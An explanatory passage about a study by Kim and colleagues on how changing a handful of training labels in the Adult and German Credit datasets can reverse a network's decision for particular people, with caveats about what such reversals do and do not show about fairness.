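Changing a single label reversed the prediction for at least seven of the people in Adult. German Credit had 600 training records, few enough for Kim and colleagues to try every eligible label. For 38 of 182 people, they found a label that reversed the prediction when changed.

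The search builds a separate dataset for each person, so no single set of 28 labels reverses 22% of the decisions in Adult. A reversal shows only that the decision depended on the changed labels, not that they were biased. Kim and colleagues leave it to experts to judge which labels are suspect. The researchers kept the random settings of training fixed, so the label changes must have caused each reversal. But training can magnify any small change, and networks trained on the original labels with different random settings might also disagree about many of these people. The study did not test this.

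Changing 28 of 27,132 labels would normally have little effect on a network's overall accuracy, but it can determine whether a particular person gets a loan. Two networks with almost the same accuracy may therefore treat that person differently, and their accuracy doesn't show which decision is fair.
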